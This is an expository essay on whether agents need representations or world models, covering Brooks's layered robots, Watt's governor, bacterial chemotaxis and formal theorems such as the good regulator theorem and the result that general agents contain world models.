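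A higher layer can override a lower one in two ways. In *suppression*, the higher layer's message replaces a lower machine's usual input for a fixed time. In *inhibition*, the higher layer blocks a lower machine's output without replacing it. When the override ends, the lower layer works as before. If the explore layer fails, Allen still wanders, and if the wander layer fails too, Allen still moves out of people's way.

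Brooks denied that Allen contained representations in the sense that artificial intelligence researchers usually meant. On the looser definition, which counts any internal stand-in that guides action, the robot's sonar readings and its running estimate of how far it has moved probably qualify. But Allen has no world model, because nothing inside it predicts what would happen if it turned left instead of right.

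Brooks originally planned to go further. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985) describes eight layers of behaviour. The lowest three are avoiding objects, wandering and exploring, and the higher five are building maps, monitoring changes, identifying objects, planning changes to the world and reasoning about how objects behave. The robots did best at the behaviours in the lowest layers. A later robot, Herbert, searched offices for drinks cans, but it was unreliable, and there is no record that it ever completed the whole task without a fault. Engineers also found that higher layers interfered so much with lower ones that a small change near the bottom could force them to redesign everything above. Brooks's robots didn't show that layers of reflexes can produce more advanced behaviour, though these difficulties don't prove that it is impossible.

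### The steam-engine governor

In *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder described the governor that James Watt designed to keep a steam engine at a steady speed as its load changed. He argued that the governor, which nobody thinks is intelligent, solves a control problem that seems to call for measurement and calculation, and that minds might work in a similar way.

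Suppose a mill disconnects some of its looms, so that the engine has less work to do.

1. The engine speeds up, and with it a vertical spindle geared to the flywheel.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends swing outwards and rise as the spindle turns faster.
3. A linkage between the arms and the steam valve partly closes the valve.
4. The engine gets less steam and slows down, the arms sink, and the valve opens again a little.

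All of this happens at once and continuously, and the engine soon settles close to its old speed. Van Gelder compared the device with an imaginary computer that would do the same job. The computer would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change, calculate the valve setting that would produce the change, adjust the valve and start again. It would need internal symbols for speed and pressure, but Watt's governor has only the moving arms, whose behaviour follows a single equation:

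$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

- $\theta$ is the angle between the arms and the vertical.
- $\omega$ is the speed of the engine, and $n$ is the gearing between engine and spindle.
- $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $l$ is the length of the arms.
- $r$ is the friction in the hinges.

When the arms hold steady, the left side and the friction term are both zero, so $\cos\theta = g / (l\,n^2\omega^2)$. Arms 40 centimetres long stand at 60 degrees when the spindle makes 67 turns a minute, and at about 47 degrees when it makes 57. Each steady speed fast enough to lift the arms therefore has its own angle, which is one reason to say that the angle represents the speed.

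Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the flywheel's speed. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), answered each of them. Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that they rely on the idea without using the word. The speed of a flywheel can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, but he thought the angle was more than a correlate because the valve mechanism uses it as an indicator of speed.

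Van Gelder then denied that the arms' angle and the engine's speed are even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. Bechtel takes this to show only that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed, as anything that can represent sometimes may. Solving the equation for $\omega$ gives the exact speed at any moment from the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration. But the linkage responds only to the angle, so the governor doesn't use the other two quantities.

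Van Gelder's last reason, which he considered the deepest, was that arm angle and engine speed constantly determine each other. He thought the concept of representation was too simple to describe this relationship. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing couldn't represent another that it also affects.

Bechtel is right that the governor's arms represent the engine's speed if a representation is any state that stands in for something and that another part of the system uses for that purpose. Some philosophers, following John Haugeland, also require that the thing represented not be reliably present. The arms fail that test because the engine is always turning the spindle. Under either definition, the governor responds only once the engine has begun to slow, whereas an engineer who knows that fifty looms will start at noon can open the valve in advance.

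### How a bacterium finds food and leaves poison

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and can't aim at anything. It swims in fairly straight runs of about a second. After each run it tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. Yet the bacteria reliably collect where food is plentiful. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs lasted longer when they led towards more food. To simplify, suppose a cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second, its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it, and both directions are equally common. Ignoring the tumbles, it moves an average of 10 micrometres closer to the food every 2.5 seconds.

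To lengthen the right runs, the cell must detect that conditions are improving. It could compare the concentrations at its two ends, or compare the present concentration with that of a moment ago. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested these possibilities in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a related bacterium. They suddenly mixed the cells into a solution with a higher but uniform concentration of a chemical that attracts them. The cells stopped tumbling and swam smoothly for a while. After a sudden drop in concentration, they tumbled much more than usual. Since the concentration was the same at both ends of each cell, the cells must have been comparing concentrations over time.

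Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached travels to the motors that turn the cell's flagella, its whip-like propellers, and makes the motors reverse, which causes the cell to tumble. When food binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less often.

A slower reaction cancels the effect. While CheA is quiet, other enzymes add chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, gradually restoring its activity. If the concentration stays constant, the cell returns to its normal rate of tumbling, however much food there is. The tags serve as a record of the concentration over the past few seconds, while the receptors respond to the current concentration, so the rate of tumbling depends on the difference between the two.

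The cell uses the same machinery, rather than a separate system, to avoid harmful chemicals. Nickel, for example, makes CheA more active, which is the opposite of an attractant's effect. A cell swimming into rising nickel tumbles sooner and is likely to leave on a different heading, while one swimming out of it makes a longer run.

On the looser definition, the tags may represent the recent past, but the bacterium has no way to predict where a run would lead. It does well because food and poison usually spread through water in gradients, so it meets weak poison at the edge before strong poison at the centre. The cell has to touch the poison to get this warning. It gets no warning of a harmful substance that its receptors don't detect, and a sudden flood of poison may kill it before changing direction could help.

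The bacterium also never has to pursue distant goals. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) compare organisms by the size, in space and time, of the largest goal they can pursue. A bacterium's goals reach no further than the local concentration of sugar, while a human can work to stabilise food prices over the coming century. Agents with only immediate goals provably need no world model, which makes it less surprising that a bacterium manages without one.

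The neuroscientist John Krakauer makes the much broader claim that most intelligent behaviour is non-representational and that animals can survive perfectly well without representations. He remarks that an arctic fox does not worry about what ice is. By representations he means what people use in deliberate thought, such as when they contemplate black holes or invent imaginary worlds. His claim is therefore compatible with Bechtel's, since a fox's brain could contain many states that stand in for prey and snow without the fox ever thinking deliberately about either.

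### Measuring search against chance

If simple organisms do so well, it would be useful to know how well. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), treat intelligence as efficient search and compare an organism with a blind searcher that makes random moves in the same situation. Their measure is

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

- $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk.
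- $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the average cost for the organism.
- $K$ is zero for an organism that does no better than chance, and each further unit means a tenfold saving.

Both searchers must have the same possible moves and face the same physical limits. Each move must also use up the same amount of time, energy or whatever other resource is being measured for both searchers.

One of Chis-Ciure and Levin's two examples is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, crawling towards a chemical signal 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. From measurements of how far these cells drift without a signal, they estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient as chance, and $K$ lies between 2.18 and 2.30. They also estimate that the amoeba's search extends about one step ahead, or a third of a second.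 An agent can evidently cut the time a blind search would take by more than 99% with almost no foresight.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's other example gives a much larger $K$. Planarian flatworms can regrow lost heads. In water containing barium chloride, most of the worms lose their heads within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new ones that tolerate the barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the old heads and the new. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right ten of these, which allows about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every thirty hours, a blind search would take about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ years. Comparing that time with 37 days gives a $K$ of about 21.

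The worm's score is presented as a minimum, but the calculation assumes that only one combination would have saved the worm. If one in a billion worked, a blind search would succeed about a billion times sooner and $K$ would fall to 12. Nobody knows the true proportion. The amoeba's score is much more reliable because it is based on measured movement. Using another standard formula for the random walk halves the amoeba's estimated blind search time and lowers its $K$ only to between 1.88 and 2.00.

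The measure also has trouble separating intelligence from ordinary physics. A marble released on the side of a bowl reaches the bottom far faster than a marble moving at random would, so it could get a high score. Chis-Ciure and Levin can answer that the goal must belong to the system and that a marble has no goals, but then the marble is excluded by the goal requirement rather than by its efficiency. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, $K$ has no term for anything inside the agent. But $K$ covers only one problem at a time, so a high score doesn't indicate how many other problems the organism could solve.

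Chis-Ciure and Levin also hold that cells and tissues compute with models of a kind, and that the pattern of voltages in a flatworm's body stores a plan of the body to be regrown. In one experiment, researchers altered this pattern in one-headed worms, which went on looking normal. When the researchers cut the worms, the pieces grew two heads. The pattern therefore guided the growth of a body that didn't yet exist, so it looks much more like a representation than the angle of the arms on Watt's governor does.

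### Dangers that give no signal

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He accepted that creatures can do a surprising amount without concepts, but only where the cues they can sense are enough to pick out a good action and rule out actions that would later cause irreversible harm. A mouse following the smell of cheese into a trap gets encouraging signals at every step until the door shuts. Brooks's robot Allen would have similar trouble with an open stairwell, because if its sonar detected no echo there, it would treat the stairwell as free space.

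Kirsh listed activities that he thought a purely reactive creature could never do. They include predicting what other agents will do, taking precautions against future dangers, following advice or a new recipe, and working out how much paper will wrap a parcel. All of them require information that the creature can't perceive at the time and must get by recall or reasoning.

In *Doing without representing?*, the philosophers Clark and Toribio (1994) thought that Brooks's robots and Watt's governor succeeded because each always had a suitable signal from the world to respond to. They called problems that lack such a signal "representation-hungry". The signal can be missing because the thing that matters is absent, as tomorrow's coffee is when someone buys the beans today, or because it is present but shares no simple physical mark with others of its kind. The Pope's ring, robes and staff, for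 example, don't look, sound or smell alike in any way that sets his possessions apart.

Clark and Toribio's own example is about macaques. A high-ranking female often decides a fight by backing one side, and she tends to back monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid fights with a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has ended. Since nothing they can see at the time marks that monkey as dangerous, they seem to be relying on stored information.

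The same test sorts dangers. A bird of prey diving at a vole casts a dark shape on the vole's eye, and the shape grows as the bird approaches. If the bird is $s$ metres across, $d$ metres away and approaching at a steady $v$ metres a second, the shape covers an angle of about $\theta = s/d$, which grows at a rate of $sv/d^2$. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

$$\frac{\theta}{d\theta/dt} = \frac{s/d}{sv/d^2} = \frac{d}{v},$$

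which is the time left before they collide. A bird 20 centimetres across, 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres a second covers 0.02 radians, growing by 0.01 radians a second, so the vole has two seconds. The vole doesn't need to know the bird's size, distance or speed, or even that it is a bird. It only needs a reflex that starts when the ratio gets small enough. The looming shape is present the whole time, so nothing has to stand in for it.

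When a fox walks behind a wall, a vole can no longer see it. If the vole then avoids the gap at the far end, where the fox could come out, something must connect its behaviour with the hidden fox. A nearby danger can also lack a single, simple sign. An alarm call, a fresh footprint and a sudden silence among the birds are very different signals, but each may mean that a fox is near. An animal could have a separate reflex for each signal. But if it learned a new way of escaping foxes and could use it at once after any of the three, that would be harder to explain without representation.

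The vole may not need a representation even to avoid the fox behind the wall. A fright might make it freeze for ten minutes, by which time the fox would probably have gone, or the wind might carry the fox's scent over the wall. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026) uses cases like these to argue that Clark and Toribio's challenge rests on a false assumption, namely that thinking usually takes place when the necessary information is missing from the surroundings. Facchin may be right about what is usual, but predators tend to make information scarce when their prey most needs it, since a hunting fox gains by approaching from downwind and out of sight.

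Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), deny that an agent needs a representation to respond to something just because that thing is absent. For example, a woman who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years may walk the same curve in the dark the night after it is removed. Nothing inside her has changed, so if she could avoid the sideboard without representing it when it was there, she can follow the same path out of habit without representing it now.

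The sideboard example refutes the claim that an agent must represent any absent thing it responds to. But according to Facchin, Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained such behaviour without representations, and they left open that somebody might. The woman's task is also easy, because she has walked that curve many times. If a vole sees a fox go behind an unfamiliar wall and chooses a safe way round on its first attempt, habit can't explain the choice, because the vole has no old route to repeat.

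### How much representation flexible behaviour needs

Coelho Mollo thinks representation in general explains nothing special about intelligence. On the usual view in cognitive science, automatic routines and perceptual biases also involve representations, yet these routines and biases are often neither general nor flexible. A more demanding kind of representation may explain the most flexible behaviour. Its parts keep roughly the same meaning in different contexts and combine in regular ways, as words do in a sentence. An animal with separate representations of foxes, walls and its own nest could combine them to represent a fox behind the nest, even if it had never met one there. Coelho Mollo allows that networks of simple units could come close enough to this, with overlapping parts and rules of combination that don't always hold, and he doesn't insist that thought works like a language.

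This account can accept that a bacterium manages without anything like a sentence. Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure would suggest that the bacterium is slightly intelligent just because it does better than a random walk. Coelho Mollo thinks calling it intelligent for that reason adds little to calling it cognitive, and he reserves "intelligent" for systems that meet his four-part behavioural standard. Experiments would have to show whether any bacterium meets that standard.

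Enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's active interaction with its environment, reply that cognition doesn't require representation. Some of them take self-maintenance to be the mark of cognition, so they count a bacterium that swims away from nickel as cognitive whether or not its methyl tags represent anything. Coelho Mollo objects that this account would make most of biology part of cognitive science, a consequence many enactivists would accept.

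Degenaar and Myin show how the reply might extend to things that aren't there. They describe imagining as a partial repetition of perceiving, and cite evidence that people who picture an object make the eye movements they would make when looking at it. If seeing a fox involves no representation, imagining one need not either, so the argument has to be about perception rather than absence. They may be right not to use the word "representation" here. But a vole that goes through some of the motions of seeing a fox at the gap, and then takes another route, has still done something before moving that a bacterium can't. An enactivist has to explain how this rehearsal changes the vole's choice in a place where it has never met a fox.

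## When pursuing many goals requires a model of the world

A vole that finds a safe way past a hidden fox probably has some information about foxes and walls, but one good choice doesn't prove it. Since 1970, several researchers have looked for a proof that would apply to any agent, animal or machine. They assume only that the agent succeeds, then work out what it must contain. The early proofs showed much less than the researchers claimed. Later proofs showed more, mainly because they assume success at many goals instead of one.

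### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied regulators, which are devices that respond to changes in a system to keep some outcome steady. With a greenhouse heater, for example, the weather is the system, the heater's setting is the response, and together they determine the outcome, which is the temperature inside. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

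Suppose that half of all days are cold. On warm days the greenhouse reaches 20 degrees whatever the heater does, while on cold days the high setting gives 20 degrees and the low setting gives 15. If the heater switches between high and low at random on cold days, the greenhouse is at 20 degrees three days in four and at 15 degrees on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.81 bits. If the heater always runs high on cold days, the entropy is zero. Choosing at random between settings that lead to different temperatures always gives a higher entropy than always using the better one, so the best heater never does it. If the settings lead to the same temperature, a random choice doesn't change the entropy, but Conant and Ashby ruled it out by considering only the simplest of the best regulators, which give exactly one response to each state of the system.

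That is all the theorem proves. Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model because its rule assigns a response to every state of the system, but the rule may assign the same response to all of them. If the owner insulates the greenhouse so well that the low setting gives 20 degrees in any weather, a heater that always runs low satisfies the theorem, though nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching the heater. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcome is desirable, so a heater that keeps the greenhouse at a steady 60 degrees is a good regulator too, even though it kills the plants.

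Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the 1970 paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He changed the theorem so that the regulator gets only indirect data about the system and must condense the data into a stored summary before it learns which task it will face.

Suppose a forecaster studies her instruments at night and leaves a note for a colleague, who will have to make one decision in the morning. If the decision is always whether to carry an umbrella, she can write the same word for a 60% chance of rain as for a 90% chance. But if it might also be whether to move a wedding indoors, which is worth the trouble only if the chance of rain is above 80%, she has to write a different note in each case. Wentworth showed that if the range of possible tasks is rich enough, the smallest adequate summary contains the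 whole probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. That distribution is a model in the ordinary sense, and the agent needs it because it doesn't know in advance what it will have to do. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this line of work to cases where chance also affects the outcome.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, in 1976. It concerns controllers that must keep something exactly on target despite a lasting disturbance. Suppose a car on a long, even hill needs 10 extra units of throttle to hold its speed, and its cruise control adds 5 units for every kilometre per hour that the car falls short. The car will settle at 2 kilometres per hour below the target, because without a shortfall there would be no extra throttle. Watt's governor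 has the same fault. Its arms hold the valve further open only by hanging lower, so a heavily loaded engine runs slightly slow.

A better cruise control adds up the shortfall in speed over time and sets the throttle according to the total. The total grows until the car reaches its target speed and then stays the same, which keeps the extra 10 units in place. The hill is a constant disturbance, and the controller has a part that stays constant unless an error changes it. In that sense, the controller contains a copy of the disturbance. On a road that rose and fell in regular waves, it would need a part that oscillated at the same frequency.

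Calling a running total a model of a hill stretches the term, since the controller couldn't use it to predict what would happen if the driver braked. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define an internal model so loosely that the definition covers systems that don't use one. It concludes that neither result is even evidence that good performance requires an internal model.

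Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that some of these models are trivial and try to explain why. On their account, an agent has a model if an observer can consistently treat its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 18 and 22 degrees. In normal running, the room is between 18 and 21 degrees whenever the heater is on, and between 19 and 22 whenever it is off. An observer can treat "on" and "off" as beliefs that the temperature is in the corresponding range. When a sensor reading switches the heater, the attributed belief changes to one that a person reasoning from the same reading could accept.

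Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent can keep its situation within acceptable limits exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs of this kind to it, including the belief that all is well. The theorem covers every successful regulator, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must attribute one unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop will keep working. A detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers must always start by building a model. Because their theorem covers both the doorstop and the detective, it can't show which tasks require a model in any substantial sense.

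### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) obtained a stronger result by assuming the agent is competent at a range of goals. They offered it as an answer to Brooks's view that an intelligent agent can use the world as its own model.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability, $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other, an assumption that rules out fatal mistakes. A world model in this setting is a table of estimates of the transition probabilities, with a known limit on the error of each.

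The goals are built from sub-goals, which are conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several sub-goals in a fixed order. Richens and colleagues also allow a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in ten set steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so this goal has a depth of ten.

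An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to some depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. This condition limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

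### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof is a method of questioning the agent. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door that opens three times in ten. A questioner doesn't know that number and can't look inside the robot, but she can set it goals. She tells it to either beep and then get through the door on at most $k$ of its next ten pushes, or flash its lamp and then get through on more than $k$. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can improve its chances only by choosing the right signal at the start.

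1. The questioner sets $k$ to 2. The door will open at most twice with a probability of 38% and more than twice with a probability of 62%, so a perfect robot flashes.
2. She sets $k$ to 3. The probabilities are now 65% for at most three openings and 35% for more, so a perfect robot beeps.
3. The robot's choice changed at 3, and there are ten pushes, so she estimates that the door opens with a probability of 0.3.

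She can tell from the robot's first signal which outcome it treats as more likely, so she doesn't have to watch it push the door. She can fill in the whole table by asking similar questions about every state, action and outcome.

An imperfect robot may change its choice at the wrong value of $k$, but not by much. If it beeps, its chance of success is at most the chance that the door opens $k$ times or fewer. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can beep only if beeping offers at least 90% of the chance that flashing does. At $k=2$ that threshold is 56%, and beeping offers only 38%, so the robot still has to flash. With a failure rate of 0.4 the threshold is 37%, so it might beep, and the questioner would then estimate the probability at 0.2. More pushes make the estimate more accurate, because the proportion of openings tends to lie closer to the true probability. They also increase the goal's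 depth. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the initial signal adds another, so ten pushes give a depth of 21.

The theorem puts a limit on the error of every estimate:

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

- $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
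- $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ is the estimate that the questioner obtains from the agent's choices.
- $n$ is the greatest depth of goal at which the agent is competent, and must be more than 1.
- $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate.

| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.005 |
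| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.0005 |

An agent can thus have a high failure rate and still encode an accurate model, provided its failure rate is no higher than that on very deep goals. Anyone who extracted the model could use it to find a good policy for any other goal in the same environment. If an agent is competent at a limited set of simple goals, its policy therefore contains enough information, in principle, for all the others.

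The theorem is much weaker for rare events. An error of 0.005 is about five times the probability of an event that happens once in a thousand tries. A depth of 101 corresponds to fifty tries, and such an event has a 95% chance of never happening in that many. An agent that treated the event as impossible would therefore give the same answers to all these questions as one that knew the true probability. The difference would matter a great deal if the event were a disaster, because an agent that took the risk a thousand times would have a 63% chance of meeting it. The agent would have to be competent at goals about 2,200 sub-goals deep just to bring the limit on the error down to the event's probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or less than perfect success need not learn about unlikely transitions.

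They also suggest that animals may have come to need world models because they have to get some tasks right the first time, when failure could kill them. That may well be true, but the theorem can't establish it, since no action in its environments is fatal.

### Immediate goals and single goals

An agent that cares only about the next state, however, needs to know which action gives it the best chance of reaching the state it wants, but not what that chance is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could put any limit on a transition probability by studying such an agent's choices, even if the agent were perfect. They imagine an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the same policy is perfect whatever the transition probabilities are.

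An agent with a single long-term goal lies somewhere in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked how much someone would learn about an unknown environment from being told which policy collects the most reward there. They considered policies that choose an action from the present state alone. With 20 states and 5 actions there are $5^{20}$ of these, or about 95 trillion. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, each policy has the same chance of being the best one, so learning which it is supplies

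$$20 \times \log_2 5 \approx 46 \text{ bits}$$

of information. The complete table for such an environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities. The best policy for one goal thus holds some information about the world, but only a small part of what a world model would contain. The amount is the same for almost any way of assigning rewards to states.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and queried them using a simplified set of goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least training and the shallowest goals to 0.031 with the most training and the deepest goals.

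For badly trained agents, with only 500 steps of experience, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, however deep the goals became. This is probably because these agents had a poor model of the environment to begin with, and deeper goals could only reveal its faults in more detail.

Every agent also failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition. The method still worked because the agents did well on average, which makes it more useful in practice than the theorem alone suggests. But all of these agents had explicit models. They learned transition probabilities from experience and used them to calculate their choices, and the questioning method recovered those probabilities without access to the agents' insides. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that agents without explicit models develop hidden ones.

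### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, but its result is weaker. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between beeping and flashing has at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the door. We therefore learn nothing from questions of this form unless the failure rate is below one half. For a probability of one half, a failure rate of 0.1 and fifty tries, the limit on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

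Cifuentes also simplified the goals. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different orders of success and failure, and the complete either-or goal covers 1,024, but goals with only two sequences can also reveal the door's probability. The questioner can ask the robot to beep and then get through once, or to flash and then fail several times in a row. If the door opens with a probability of 0.3, a perfect robot chooses three failures in a row (probability 0.34) over one success, but one success over four failures (probability 0.24). These two choices show that the door's probability lies between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

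Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. This is because the goals still refer to the true states and set no time limit. A robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, and, as Cifuentes points out, the agent can achieve such a goal without realising it. It needs knowledge only for its opening signal. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, and everything looked alike, a perfect agent would not need to know anything about the transition probabilities. We can therefore infer little from the result about animals or robots that have to act on what they see.

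In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. They assume that a questioner can restart the environment and recreate the agent's earlier experience.

### Average performance and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement of competence at every goal with a limit on average regret, and allowed agents to act at random. The argument treats each goal as a bet on whether something will happen. For a single bet,

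$$\text{regret} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m},$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet and $m$ is the distance of the event's probability from one half. If an event has a 90% chance, a regret of 0.05 means that the agent bets the wrong way less than 6% of the time. If the event has a 55% chance, the same regret allows it to bet the wrong way about 27% of the time. On an even chance the two bets are equally good, so regret doesn't limit the agent's choice at all.

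Average regret is a more realistic standard, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Nayebi's limit on the average error includes a regret term that doesn't shrink as the goals become deeper. Low average regret also doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about a particular danger. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and an agent could be completely wrong about one of them while adding only 0.0005 to its average error.

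Nayebi's results on memory apply to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Suppose a vole is looking at a wall. In half of all cases, it has just seen a fox go behind the wall, and there is a 90% chance that a fox will come out at the far end. In the other half, it has seen no fox, and the chance is 10%. The wall looks the same in both cases, so a vole with no memory must bet the same way in both and will be right half the time. A vole with a memory could be right 90% of the time. The forgetful vole's average regret is 0.44 no matter how it mixes its bets. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with low enough regret must have different internal states after two histories if they call for opposite and confident bets.

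This gives some firm support to Clark and Toribio's argument about absent things. If the vole behaves correctly in both cases, something about it must differ between them. But in the proof, any lasting difference counts as memory. A vole that froze in fright after seeing the fox would also meet the condition, so the theorem can't establish whether the difference is a representation.

Simple bets also don't reveal an agent's probabilities. An agent that bets on rain may behave the same way whether the chance is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi proves that even perfect bets of this kind can leave the probabilities undetermined. The remedy, which resembles the wedding question in Wentworth's setting, is to ask the agent to choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then repeat the question with other lotteries. Ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances are enough to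 recover a perfect agent's probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. If the agent has an average regret of 0.01, this limit rises to 0.15.

Even a perfect table of transition probabilities doesn't always show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For example, two gambling machines might each have a left and a right button. On the first, a hidden coin flip determines whether the player wins, whichever button she presses. On the second, the flip determines which button wins. Each button wins half the time on either machine, so their transition probabilities are the same. But if a player presses left and loses, pressing right would have won on the second machine and not on the first. Nayebi uses an example of this form to show that the theorems guarantee knowledge of what would follow from an action, but not of what would have followed from a different one.

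### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, an agent could answer the questions about the 20-state environment from a list, without ever working out what any action would lead to. With 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and fifty values of $k$ for each, the list needs 100,000 entries, each either "beep" or "flash". Another 400 entries can give the direction to move from any state towards any other. The agent looks up its signal, goes to the right state and repeats the right action. It would succeed on these goals as often as any agent could, and a questioner could extract the transition probabilities from it.

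Block's lookup machine raises the same problem for intelligence. A lookup table that met the regret bound would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner does. So although the theorem limits what a competent agent can be ignorant of, it does not settle whether intelligence depends on how the agent produces its behaviour.

The list of 100,000 answers is wasteful, however, because the fifty answers about any one outcome are all "flash" up to some value of $k$ and "beep" from there on. An agent could replace them with a single number, the value at which they change, and divide it by fifty to estimate the transition probability. An agent with little storage thus has a good reason to keep something close to an explicit world model. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* argues more generally that if an agent can store only a limited number of ready-made responses, and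 it keeps meeting situations unlike any of them, then training or evolution will favour agents that model their environment. The argument doesn't show that these agents must plan, because an agent might get from its model to a response by some simpler calculation, as the agent with the shortened list does when it compares $k$ with a stored number.

The questioner also relies on the agent being competent, which the agent itself may not know. In Harwood and colleagues' example, the policy "always take the first action" carries the same 46 bits as any other policy, but only for someone who has learned that it is the best one. A machine that can only take the first action also carries those bits if it happens to be in an environment where that policy is best. This is less of a worry for Richens and colleagues' theorem, because an agent would need extraordinary luck to answer thousands of questions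 about different outcomes correctly. But a designer could still have supplied the answers, as Block's programmers did.

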